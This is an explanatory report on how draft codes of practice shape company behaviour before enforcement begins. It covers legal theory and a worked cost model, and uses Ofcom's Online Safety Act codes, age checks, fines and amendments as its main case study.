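# How draft codes of practice become de facto safety standards before they are enforced

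## What a code of practice is and why firms respond before it is enforced

A code of practice sets out measures a firm can take to meet broader legal duties. Legislatures usually write those duties in general terms. For example, an employer must keep workers safe, a website must protect children, and a developer must assess the risks of its product. The code describes specific ways to do this, and in most cases it is not binding in itself. Guidance, which is a regulator's published view of what its rules require, is looser still. Regulators use codes and guidance in workplace safety, company governance, data protection, finance and online safety, and they have begun to use them for advanced AI.

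Regulators often publish a draft code one to several years before they can penalise anyone for breaching the duties behind it. The enforcement gap is the time from the first published draft to the first day penalties are possible. Some firms use it to change their products, some try to change the draft, and some carry on as before. A set of practices becomes a de facto standard if, during this gap, most of the relevant firms end up following it, or investors, customers and courts start judging firms by it.

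### From statute to first penalty

The route varies by country and statute. A British or European code usually goes through the following steps after the legislature passes the statute.

1. **Draft.** The regulator, or a group it convenes, publishes a first text. The enforcement gap starts here.
2. **Consultation.** Firms, campaigners and researchers send written replies or attend drafting meetings.
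3. **Final text.** The regulator publishes a revised version, often with an account of what it changed and why.
4. **Approval.** A minister, a parliament or another public body signs the text off.
5. **Duties apply.** Firms now owe the legal duty that the code helps them meet.
6. **Powers apply.** The regulator can now penalise a breach. If this comes later than step five, the time in between is a grace period.
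7. **First case.** The regulator investigates a firm, often beginning with a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. A penalty may follow.

The gap closes at step six, although a firm may wait a good deal longer before it sees a competitor fined.

American agencies follow a similar sequence for full regulations, which, unlike codes, bind firms directly. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) describes the process. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments for 30 to 60 days. It then either withdraws the proposal or publishes a final rule with an effective date. Much of the statistical evidence on how firms treat unfinished rules comes from this American process, so applying it to codes requires some care.

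### Four kinds of legal effect

What a firm risks by departing from a finished code depends on the effect that the law gives it.

Under a safe harbour, such as the one in Ofcom's online safety codes, a firm that follows the code's measures is treated as meeting its duty. A firm can still use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

Under "comply or explain", a company either follows a provision or publishes its reasons for doing something else. The main British example is the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains for listed companies. Only the disclosure is binding. The UK Listing Rules require companies to report and explain any departure, as Mondaq's *Corporate reporting: FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* notes.

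Other codes are admissible as evidence in court. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issues Approved Codes of Practice. If a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow the relevant provisions, the court will find the firm at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way (HSE, 2024). Codes from the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, have a weaker effect. Failing to follow one does not by itself make anyone liable, but a court must take a relevant provision into account, according to the statutory text reproduced by Better Regulation.

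Ordinary guidance has the least force. Firms are free to ignore HSE's guidance, though a firm that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it. *Judicial Review and Guidance*, a British legal article, says that guidance does not generally create rights or obligations, but that statutes increasingly dictate its form, content and consultation process, which makes guidance harder to distinguish from law.

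The forms overlap. An Approved Code of Practice also protects the firm that follows it, on the specific matters it covers. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives signatories a way to demonstrate compliance. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the European Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

A draft has none of these effects. The Information Commissioner's provision, for instance, applies only to times when the code was in force, and the rule of evidence for workplace codes requires an approved code at the time of the alleged breach. A firm that acts on a draft gains no legal protection at that point and is betting on what the final text will contain.

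### Complying early, shaping the draft or ignoring it

Early compliance means adopting a measure because a draft or unenforced code contains it, before any penalty is possible. Shaping means trying to change the draft through consultation replies, drafting meetings, lobbying or a public refusal to sign. Ignoring means carrying on as before. A firm can do all three at once with different parts of the same draft.

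Early compliance is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that the draft caused the change. Suppose a company adds age checks six months after a draft recommends them. It might have already planned to add them, or it might have been responding to a scandal or another country's law. The company and the regulator may both find it convenient to credit the draft.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with firms that the draft left out. *Real effects of proposed scope 3 disclosures* (2025) uses a US climate proposal that allows this comparison. In March 2022, the US securities regulator proposed that all companies filing with it disclose the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2). It also proposed requiring companies to disclose emissions elsewhere in their supply chains (Scope 3) if these were material or if the company had set targets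 that covered them, but it exempted smaller reporting companies from this part. The regulator did not issue the final rule until March 6, 2024, so researchers can compare larger and exempt firms over those two years. If the larger firms started measuring Scope 3 emissions faster than the exempt ones, and the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, the proposal is a plausible cause.

The comparison has weak points. Large companies face more pressure from investors with or without the proposal. An exempt company may start measuring because a large customer needs its figures, which would make the proposal look less influential than it was. The starting date is also unclear, since the study treats a regulator's statement in 2021 as an early signal that disclosure might become compulsory.

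When no exempt group exists, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. A company is probably responding to the draft if it makes the change only in the country where the draft applies, drops the change when the regulator drops the measure, or copies an arbitrary detail of the draft, such as a specific number of days. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

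Talking about a measure is also weaker evidence of early compliance than adopting it. The 2024 revision of the UK Corporate Governance Code took effect on January 1, 2025, except for Provision 29, on risk management and internal control, which applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) covered the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen companies. More than half already mentioned the new provision, and many described how they were preparing for it. These statements are a sign of early compliance, but writing them takes much less work than setting up a new system of controls.

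Firms can also respond in stages. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, studied banks facing Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the rules were final, affected banks first lobbied against them and made strategic changes to their financial reporting, then altered their business models to reduce the rules' effect on them. Some of that looks more like avoidance than compliance, since a bank that shrinks a business line has not adopted a safer way of running it. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to measure a regulation's effects from its announcement. A study that started at adoption would have counted much of the banks' response as normal behaviour.

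### A worked example

Firms facing the same draft can reasonably choose differently, as an example with invented figures shows. A draft code contains a measure that costs *c* = £10 million to adopt and has probability *q* of remaining in the final text. A firm that waits for the final text and then rushes pays an extra *r* = £4 million and faces expected penalties of *e* = £2 million for being late.

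A firm that acts early pays £10 million whatever happens. A firm that waits pays nothing if the measure disappears and £16 million if it survives, so its expected cost is £16 million times *q*. Acting early is cheaper if

*c* < *q*(*c* + *r* + *e*),

which here means 10 < 16*q*, or *q* above 0.625.

The threshold falls as the cost of rushing rises. If *r* doubles to £8 million because the work needs scarce engineers, the firm should act early once *q* passes 0.5. With no extra cost for rushing and no penalty for lateness, acting early never saves the firm money under these assumptions. A regulator that grants a long grace period therefore weakens one of the main reasons to start before the text is final.

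For a firm that would wait anyway, a lobbying campaign that lowers *q* by 0.2 is worth up to £3.2 million (0.2 × £16 million). It is worth less to a firm that would otherwise have acted early. At *q* = 0.7, that firm would spend £10 million on acting early. If lobbying lowers *q* to 0.5, waiting costs £8 million, so the firm gains only £2 million. Once a firm has adopted the measure, a lower *q* saves it nothing, and it may prefer the measure to survive so that its competitors have to pay too.

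Another firm may expect to lose only £0.5 million in penalties if it never complies, perhaps because it is small, based abroad or unlikely to attract attention. On cost alone, this firm ignores the code whatever the value of *q*.

Two studies of US federal rules help estimate *q*. Chang and colleagues tracked nearly 43,000 rule proposals since 1995 and found that about two-thirds became final rules, after 21 months on average. The rest were withdrawn, after 41 months on average. Even in rules that became final, only 32% of the individual obligations proposed reappeared in recognisable form, according to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), which compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules sentence by sentence. The table applies both sets of figures to the invented firm.

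| Source of *q* | *q* | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proposals that become final (Chang and colleagues) | 0.67 | £10.7m | Act early |
| Break-even point | 0.625 | £10.0m | Either |
| Single obligations, Treasury rules (Leahey) | 0.57 | £9.1m | Wait |
| Single obligations, all agencies (Leahey) | 0.32 | £5.1m | Wait |
| Single obligations, Interior rules (Leahey) | 0.19 | £3.0m | Wait |

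A proposed rule is likely to become final, but any particular requirement in it is likely to be dropped. Engineering teams usually need to know whether a particular requirement will survive, although Leahey's figures probably make waiting look too attractive. The method matches wording, so it counts an obligation as gone even if the agency rewrote it heavily but kept its substance. The share of obligations that survived in substance must therefore be higher than 32%, but nobody has measured how much higher. Leahey also found about 6,700 obligations in final rules that had no counterpart in the proposal, so even a firm that adopted an entire draft would have had more to do.

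Firms seem to respond to the likelihood that a proposal will become final. In Chang and colleagues' data, companies with more relevant proposals pending had higher overheads and lower profits, and the effect was larger when the proposals were more likely to become final. These companies also cut capital investment, especially when the proposals covered unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that some were waiting until the rules were clearer. An earlier version of *Follow the Pipeline* also reported more spending on lobbying and larger cash reserves. None of this shows that a firm adopted any particular measure, since hiring either safety engineers or lawyers would raise overheads.

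### Pressures beyond the fine

The calculation counts only the regulator's penalties, and other people can make a firm pay for departing from a code.

A large customer can write a draft's measures into a contract, and the supplier then owes them under contract law, whatever powers the regulator has. Governments buy enough to make this effective. Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of warning letters from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which allege a breach and set a deadline for fixing it. In some cases the FDA has advised government purchasers not to deal with the recipient until it has addressed the matter. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so the recipient often has little choice but to comply.

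Insurers and courts could have a similar influence. An insurer pricing liability cover needs some test of whether an applicant is careful, and a regulator's published draft is an easy one to use. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and a draft that competitors already follow may help to show what was reasonable. It is hard to say how much influence insurers or courts have in practice.

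The evidence on investors is better. In the FRC's yearly samples of 100 companies, the number disclosing a departure from at least one provision of the Corporate Governance Code fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63, 28 and then 25 in 2025. The FRC did not want this decline. According to its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), some stakeholders have turned a flexible framework into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot depart. An FRC statement (2026) describes a culture of suspicion towards departures among investors, their advisers and companies themselves, which leads companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

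The FRC's reviewers found that several companies reporting full compliance had departed from the code without disclosing it, so the fall from 73 to 25 probably overstates how much companies changed the way they run themselves. The Corporate Governance Code is also long established and already in force, which makes it better evidence of what investors can do without fines than of how quickly they would react to a new draft.

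Encouragement from a regulator can also influence firms. Chang and Sokol used a two-year survey of 432 large Taiwanese firms to separate the effects of the competition authority's outreach from those of its enforcement. They found that outreach significantly increased the adoption of programmes for complying with competition law. Compliance staff may also have their own reasons for wanting to follow a code, which is part of Parrillo's explanation of American guidance, discussed below.

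### Wu: threats as a way to regulate new industries

Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether regulators should be able to change behaviour without making law, and most are suspicious of the practice. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends it for rapidly changing industries, where a binding rule would fix the law for a long time on the basis of poorly understood facts, and doing nothing would let the industry set its norms and business models without public input. A warning about what the agency may do later can influence the industry while these are still forming, and the agency can withdraw the warning if it proves mistaken. Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the facts are clearer.

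In one of Wu's examples, Michael Powell, then chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called on broadband companies in 2004 to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC had no rule requiring this. The following year, its enforcement staff investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company signed a settlement and paid $15,000 in less than a month.

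Wu's definition of a threat excludes "mere policy guidelines", because a threat must include some warning of agency action. A draft code fits this definition better than ordinary guidance does, since it describes the conduct the regulator wants and is backed by a statute whose penalties will take effect later. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, prefers a broader definition that includes guidelines, because they can form part of a threatening pattern.

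Brito, replying to Wu, argues that agencies have options besides a premature rule and no action. An agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start making a rule and stop. His more damaging objection is that Wu plays down the harm from a mistaken threat. Wu reasons that firms are free to ignore a threat, but his case for threats depends on firms changing what they do in response. If they do, a regulator's mistakes cost money, and mistakes are more likely in the fast-moving industries for which Wu recommends threats. Brito adds that nobody can reliably tell a "dynamic" industry from a stable one, so restricting threats to dynamic industries would not limit their use much. He also argues that firms cannot plan around an official's wishes as they can around published rules.

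Public consultation partly answers this objection, because regulators invite firms to point out errors in a draft code before the text is final. Powell's speech went through no such process. But consultation does not help a firm that has already spent £10 million on a measure the regulator then deletes. Nor does it prevent private pressure, since officials may still discuss the draft with firms out of public view. Álvarez Ugarte's main concern is that officials often convey threats in meetings and letters that outsiders never see, and that American courts can try to separate lawful persuasion from unlawful coercion only in the rare cases that reach them.

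### Parrillo: why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

The fullest study of how non-binding texts acquire force is by Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), who interviewed 135 people from US agencies, industry and campaign groups across eight areas of regulation. The pressure to follow guidance turned out to be real and sometimes overwhelming. Parrillo traces it to four features of the regulatory system:

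- Some firms need an agency's approval before they can act, for a permit or a payment, and will do whatever seems likely to secure it.
- Firms under constant supervision expect to break some rule eventually, so they build up goodwill in advance by following guidance.
- Companies now employ many compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reason to stay on good terms with the agency.
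- Firms fear enforcement, to a degree that depends on the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction.

The worked example includes only the last of these, as a single number. The others can operate before a regulator has any power to fine, provided the firm expects to deal with that regulator for years. Firms for which these incentives are weak seem likely to ignore a draft. Parrillo found weak incentives among smaller firms under workplace safety regulation, in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, and among non-bank financial companies overseen by the US consumer finance regulator.

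An agency could relieve the pressure by agreeing to exceptions. According to Parrillo, agencies often refuse because competitors complain about special treatment, campaigners and legislators suspect favouritism, and one exception brings requests for more. An agency can publish its reasons for each exception and apply them to every similar firm, which Parrillo calls "principled flexibility", but many agencies lack the staff time to do this. Parrillo therefore attributes the binding effect of guidance mainly to institutional causes rather than bad faith.

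Critics of the agencies dispute this. The CEI's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from a Washington think tank that favours less regulation, argues that agencies use guidance to bind the public without adequate notice, and accuses the Biden administration of wanting to maximise administrative power. Parrillo's interviews are better evidence of motive than that accusation. They can also show how pressure works, and where it is strong or weak, but they cannot show what share of firms follow a given document. An admiring review in Jotwell contrasts in-depth interviews of this kind with surveys that allow statistical analysis. The interviewees were also not a random sample, because Parrillo found many of them through officials and members of the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that commissioned the underlying study. *Policies that Bind?*, which surveyed participants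 in 41 FDA policies, concludes that the field needs more quantitative research.

### Edelman: when firms' practices define compliance

Wu and Parrillo describe regulators influencing firms, while the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied influence in the other direction. The US Congress banned employment discrimination in broad terms and left employers to work out what compliance looked like. Employers created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, shows how such structures became signs of compliance, first inside organisations and then in the courts, where they influenced what judges took compliance to mean. The law thus takes part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to govern, a process they call legal endogeneity. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) extends the argument to civil rights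 law as a whole and concludes that courts defer to structures that may do little to reduce discrimination.

Firms are more likely to shape a standard through their own compliance when legal duties are vague, there is no agreed measure of results, and lawyers and consultants tell firms what the law requires. A delay before enforcement can create all three conditions. The duty is broad and the regulator has no cases to learn from, so when it finishes the text, the procedures firms have already set up are the most concrete examples of compliance available. On this account, complying early is hard to distinguish from shaping the standard, because a firm that moves first also helps decide what the standard will be.

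The difficulty with the theory is that a firm's own procedures are sometimes good. A grievance system can resolve grievances, and a regulator that copies a well-tested practice from industry may write a better code than it would have written alone. To show that a standard is merely symbolic, a researcher needs evidence about outcomes, such as injuries or discriminatory dismissals, as well as evidence that regulators or judges deferred to the firm. Edelman's evidence comes from judges, who see one dispute at a time and mostly after the event. But a specialist regulator with inspectors and the power to demand internal data can check whether a policy works, if it has enough staff and chooses to.

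## Ofcom's online safety codes

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, regulates online safety under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which became law on October 26, 2023. The Act covers social media, search engines, messaging and dating apps, games, file-sharing services and pornography sites. These services must reduce the risk of illegal content such as fraud, terrorist material and child sexual abuse. They must also protect children from some legal content, including pornography and posts that promote eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in very serious cases it can ask a court to block a site in the UK.

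Ofcom published draft codes on illegal content two weeks after the Act passed, and draft codes on protecting children the following May. The table gives the main dates for both, and for a later amendment on intimate images shared without consent.

| Stage | Illegal content | Protection of children | Intimate-image amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 9, 2023 | May 2024 | June 30, 2025 |
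| Final decision | December 16, 2024 | April 2025 | May 18, 2026 |
| Takes effect | March 17, 2025 | July 25, 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Draft to effect | 16 months | 14 months | 15 months |

### Why the duties waited for the codes

The delay was part of the Act's design. Under section 51, most of the safety duties apply only from the day the first code about them comes into force. Social media companies therefore had no safety duty on illegal content under the Act until March 17, 2025. Ofcom's power to penalise a breach took effect the same day as the duty.

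Tying the duty to a code gives firms a description of how to comply before they face a broad obligation and very large fines. It also means slow drafting postpones the duty, so a firm that dislikes the duty has a reason to welcome a long consultation. Parliament limited the delay by giving Ofcom 18 months to submit the first drafts to the government, with one possible extension of up to a year. Ofcom finished its decisions on illegal content four months early, as it noted in *Time for tech firms to act* (2024).

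Two other obligations had their own timetables. Services had to finish assessing their risk of illegal content by March 16, 2025, the day before the safety duties began. Websites that publish their own pornography, rather than host users' uploads, come under a separate part of the Act that does not depend on a code. Their duty to check ages began in January 2025, and Ofcom opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) the same month.

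### Who writes a code and what legal effect it has

Ofcom drafts the codes and must consult twelve people or groups listed in section 41, including representatives of the companies, users, children and people harmed online. It then sends the draft to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who can order changes to meet Britain's international obligations or for reasons such as national security and public safety. For most codes, those reasons must be exceptional. The minister cannot order Ofcom to include a particular measure.

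Either House of Parliament then has 40 days, not counting long recesses, to reject the draft, but neither can amend it. If neither rejects it, Ofcom must issue the code as it stands, and it takes effect 21 days later. Ofcom issued the illegal-content codes on February 24, 2025, according to its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), and the children's code on July 4, according to its *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026). The 21-day rule puts their effective dates at March 17 and July 25.

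Ofcom's final decision ends most of the uncertainty for firms, because Parliament can only accept or reject the whole text. The probability *q* that a measure survives, as used in the earlier worked example, is then close to 1. But for both codes, firms then had only about three months left, so a company that needed longer to build something had to start from the draft.

A service qualifies for the safe harbour in section 49 if it uses the measures relevant to it, and Ofcom aimed some measures only at larger or riskier platforms. A company that chooses a different method has to have particular regard to privacy and freedom of expression, and Ofcom has to consider how much of the service the method covers. Ofcom reminded companies in its *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) that alternatives have to meet the child safety duties equally well.

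The safe harbour does not cover the duties to assess risk. A service can adopt every relevant measure in a code and still break the law if it has no adequate risk assessment.

Under section 50, departing from a code has much the same effect in court as departing from one of the Information Commissioner's codes. Ofcom must also take a code's relevant provisions into account when it enforces the Act, but only those that were in force at the time.

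### What changed between the draft and the final text

Ofcom received more than 200 responses to its draft on illegal content. The measures it changed as a result include one on child abuse images and one on fraud.

The first measure uses hash matching, in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. Ofcom's final text extended this measure to smaller file-hosting and file-storage services, which it considered at particularly high risk of being used to distribute the images. The second measure asks platforms to set up a dedicated channel for scam reports from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations with fraud expertise. Ofcom lengthened its list of these organisations. By the end of 2025, they were telling Ofcom that platforms had made it easier to report fraud directly, but Ofcom thought platforms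 still had substantially more to do.

Ofcom credited both changes to "feedback" without naming anyone. Small file hosts are unlikely to have asked for the wider hash-matching measure, since they have to pay for it. In *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, says its evidence shaped a further extension of hash matching in November 2026 to more sites, including pornography services. The charity has reason to advertise its influence, but the direction of the change at least fits its account.

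Both revisions made the code stricter, whereas most discussions of lobbying would lead readers to expect a weaker one. However, both come from Ofcom's own announcement, and a regulator that wants to look firm will publicise the measures it strengthened ahead of any it relaxed. The revisions do show that a firm exempt under a draft risks being covered by the final code. A small file host that concluded from the 2023 draft that it would not need to use hash matching would have learned in December 2024 that it did, three months before the code took effect.

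### Age checks arrived on the deadline

Age checks are the best-documented response to the codes. The children's code recommends "highly effective age assurance" for services that allow pornography and some other harmful content. This means reliably establishing whether a user is an adult, which asking them to tick a box does not do. Accepted methods include estimating age from a photograph of the user's face and matching the photograph to an identity document.

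On June 26, 2025, a month before the deadline, Ofcom's *UK's major porn providers agree to age checks from next month* (2025) named Pornhub and twelve other services that had promised to introduce age checks. Ofcom later used its legal powers to collect data from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) reports 3 million completed checks in the first half of 2025 and more than 69 million in the second half. Most of the services introduced their checks on or around July 25, the day the duty began.

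The draft had then been public for 14 months and the final decision for three. These companies must have done some work beforehand, since choosing a supplier and connecting its software to a large website takes time. But most of them seem to have switched the checks on only when Ofcom could penalise them for not having them, so this was preparation rather than early compliance. The 3 million earlier checks are also poor evidence of early compliance, because sites publishing their own pornography had been required to run checks since January.

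Sites had a strong reason to delay age checks because they risked losing visitors. Traffic fell sharply at many pornography sites that introduced checks, while some sites without them became more popular. UK visits to pornography sites had fallen by a third by December 2025, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). A site that introduced checks first would have lost visitors to every competitor that had not, so adopting early cost more than adopting late, whereas the worked example assumed the cost was the same. A common deadline reduced this disadvantage.

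Large sites complied much more often than small ones. All ten of the most popular pornography services had age checks by June 2026. Across the top 100, the number with checks rose from 41 in August 2025 to 64 in June 2026. Of the remaining 36, ten were blocking British visitors and 26 were doing neither. When Ofcom grouped about 200 popular sites by earlier traffic, around 90% of the higher-traffic sites had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the lower-traffic ones.

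These counts are rough. Ofcom's March *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reported that 77 of the top 100 had checks at the end of January, and seven more blocked the UK. The number with checks could have dropped from 77 to 64 even if no site removed them, because visitors may have moved to sites without checks, pushing those sites into the top 100 and others out. Ofcom may also have compiled the two lists differently.

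Ofcom's guidance influenced which age checks the companies chose. It lists seven methods capable of being highly effective and allows others. All 32 services offered at least one of the seven, and the pornography services used almost nothing else. In January 2026, Ofcom published a blog post raising concerns about sites that let visitors start a video and asked for an age check only partway through, usually just before any nudity. By early April, none of the pornography services in Ofcom's sample did this, and Ofcom thinks the post may be the reason.

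Other sites followed the code less closely. It recommends showing nothing until the visitor has passed the age check. Ofcom's tracking study of children aged 8 to 14 recorded visits to 118 pornography services with age checks, and only 45% of them showed nothing before the check. Most of the rest showed blurred or non-explicit images first, which Ofcom considers much riskier because the site has to sort its images correctly. Some of these sites may publish only their own pornography, in which case the code does not apply.

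Evidence on outcomes is mixed, which is relevant to Edelman's concern that procedures can become symbols of compliance. Age checks seem to deter many children from pornography sites that have them, but 47% of the pornography services that children visited had none. On social media, some of the services most popular with children use software that infers age from a user's behaviour. Ofcom did not include this method in its guidance and suspects the method has missed large numbers of children. The proportion of children who encounter harmful content of any kind online has not changed.

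### Sites that left and sites that did nothing

A service can also avoid the duties by leaving the UK market. Ofcom accepts geoblocking, which means refusing connections from UK internet addresses, as a way to protect UK users. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) describes how one of its teams contacted small but risky services. Two sites dedicated to graphic violence and serious injury then added age checks. Seven others blocked UK users; five of these had similar content and two were dedicated to suicide.

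Ofcom counts the exit of some harmful sites as a success, but harmless services left too. In December 2024, the operator of Microcosm, a host of about 300 small forums, announced that the forums would close on March 16, 2025, the day before the illegal-content duties began. The operator was responding to the final text of the codes before any penalty was possible, but closing the forums was not early compliance in any useful sense. It is hard to say how many other forums closed, because members sometimes step in to keep a forum running, and Ofcom's data on age checks comes from its sample of 32 services and from popular pornography sites.

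Judged on July 2025 alone, Pornhub would have looked like a straightforward case of compliance, but it changed course more than once. Its owner, Aylo, had promised age checks in June 2025 but restricted British access in early 2026. It then agreed to readmit unregistered users who verified their age through Apple's device checks, as *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in May. Ofcom replied that the platform, not the device maker, was responsible for keeping children out. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo was meeting its duty.

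The 26 sites in the top 100 with neither checks nor a block resemble the last firm in the worked example, which ignores a code because it expects to lose little by doing so. Ofcom suggests that smaller sites may struggle to pay for the checks or cope with the loss of visitors. Whether the sites expect a penalty depends on how Ofcom has used its powers.

### Fines, and how few companies have paid them

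Ofcom started enforcing immediately. On March 17, 2025, it launched a programme on file-storage and file-sharing services and asked several firms for their risk assessments by the end of the month, according to Tabahriti's Reuters report, *Tech firms must start protecting UK users from illegal content*. By October it had investigated 69 platforms, according to *Ofcom publishes enforcement update* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. It had also imposed its first fine, of £20,000 plus £100 a day, on a provider that had not answered its requests for information. Coast FM's *Porn provider fined £1m by Ofcom* names the provider as the online forum 4chan.

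Larger fines followed, mostly over age checks:

- In December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million. AVS had age checks, but a user could pass them by holding up a photograph of somebody else. Daily penalties later added £18,000, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*.
- In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no checks and £50,000 for not responding to an information request.
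- Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) for June lists fines of £950,000 on the provider of a suicide forum and £600,000 on Youngtek Solutions, which has since introduced checks. By then 4chan owed £540,000, partly for not carrying out an adequate risk assessment.
- In July, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of Fapello, a pornography site, £630,000. The site blocked the UK.
- In September, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks.

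*Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines over age-assurance failures* (Antoniou, 2026) describes the February cases as a decisive move from overseeing compliance to punishing breaches. However, most of the fines Ofcom has imposed remain unpaid. Its online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of October 6 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Two of the providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

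Griffiths explained that most of the services Ofcom had pursued were small and based abroad. If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom has to find its owners and its money, then hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some companies have registered in places that disclose little about them for this reason. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income solely because a fine is unpaid; Ofcom has to show that the breach is continuing. A company can therefore break the rules, block British visitors once it is fined, and leave the fine unpaid, and there is little more Ofcom can do quickly. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider closing this gap.

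The fines may still have had some effect. Youngtek, Fapello and the site fined in September all changed their behaviour, although the investigations may have influenced them more than the fines did. Unpaid fines on small foreign companies are also a poor guide to how large ones would behave. Griffiths thinks large firms are more likely to pay, and they are also more likely to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue.

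By late 2026, Ofcom was scrutinising some of these larger firms. It had investigated more than 100 platforms in the first 18 months and was investigating Aylo. In October, it received X's first quarterly report on how the platform handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag (Ofcom, 2026).

### A second round of drafts

Ofcom began preparing its first amendments before the original codes were in force. On the day it published the final illegal-content codes in December 2024, it announced that it would propose further measures, including hash matching for intimate images and plans for emergencies such as the summer 2024 riots. It consulted on them from June 30, 2025.

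Ofcom decided in February 2026 to rule on the intimate-image measure before the others, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026), and confirmed the measure in May in its *Statement* (2026). The minister laid the amendment before Parliament on June 1. The measure applies to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and to high-risk services that specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. These services should compare images with a suitable database of hashes, have human moderators review an appropriate proportion of what the software finds, and check the software's performance at least every six months.

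Some services already used hash matching against intimate images before Ofcom confirmed the measure, though not necessarily because of the draft.

Measures on crisis response followed on June 18, in Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) and a parallel amendment to the children's code. Under the drafts, platforms at risk of spreading terrorism, hate and similar content should write an emergency plan, name a response team and review their decisions afterwards. Large ones should also give the police a dedicated channel to use during a crisis. Ofcom expected these measures to take effect in autumn 2026. It skipped two measure numbers in the children's version because it had already used them for other proposed measures.

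Unlike in the first round, the duty to tackle illegal content was already enforceable when Ofcom published the intimate-image draft, so the regulator could have penalised a platform that took no adequate steps against these images. The amendment changed what a platform has to do to qualify for the safe harbour. Because companies already face an enforceable duty, they are likely to take later drafts more seriously than they took the first.

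On September 9, Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme on intimate images and told platforms to have hash matching in place by the measure's September 30 deadline or prove that they had an equally effective alternative. It planned to consult again before the end of the year on a new legal requirement to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out stronger measures against child abuse images. A large platform now faces some measures in force, others awaiting their start date and others still in draft.

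### Does the safe harbour turn a minimum into a maximum?

Campaigners, including the Online Safety Act Network, a British policy group, have criticised the safe harbour because it gives companies no legal reason to do more than the code recommends. If a platform's own risk assessment identifies a danger that the code does not address, section 49 still treats the platform as meeting its safety duty as long as it uses every relevant measure in the code. An engineer who proposes an extra safeguard therefore cannot justify its cost by saying that the law requires it.

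Ofcom says the minimum will rise. It called its first codes "a firm foundation on which to build" and has since added to them. It also said that the largest and riskiest platforms were not yet using many of the original measures. If so, even companies that treated the code as a maximum would have had to improve.

The intimate-image measure shows how much this answer depends on how quickly Ofcom can amend the code. From March 2025 until the end of September 2026, a platform could meet the code without using hash matching to detect these images. Ofcom knew the technique worked and acknowledged that AI image generators were making the abuse more common. For those 18 months, the critics were largely right about this measure. The amendment then fixed the problem, but the same problem can arise with any new danger that spreads faster than Ofcom can consult.

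Ofcom can also press companies directly. In spring 2026 it publicly demanded that the services children use most do more to protect them, and by May, Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to significant new measures against grooming. This looks more like Wu's regulation by threat than like applying a code. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation in Britain, and a company that had already adopted every relevant measure would have a good legal argument for refusing to do more.

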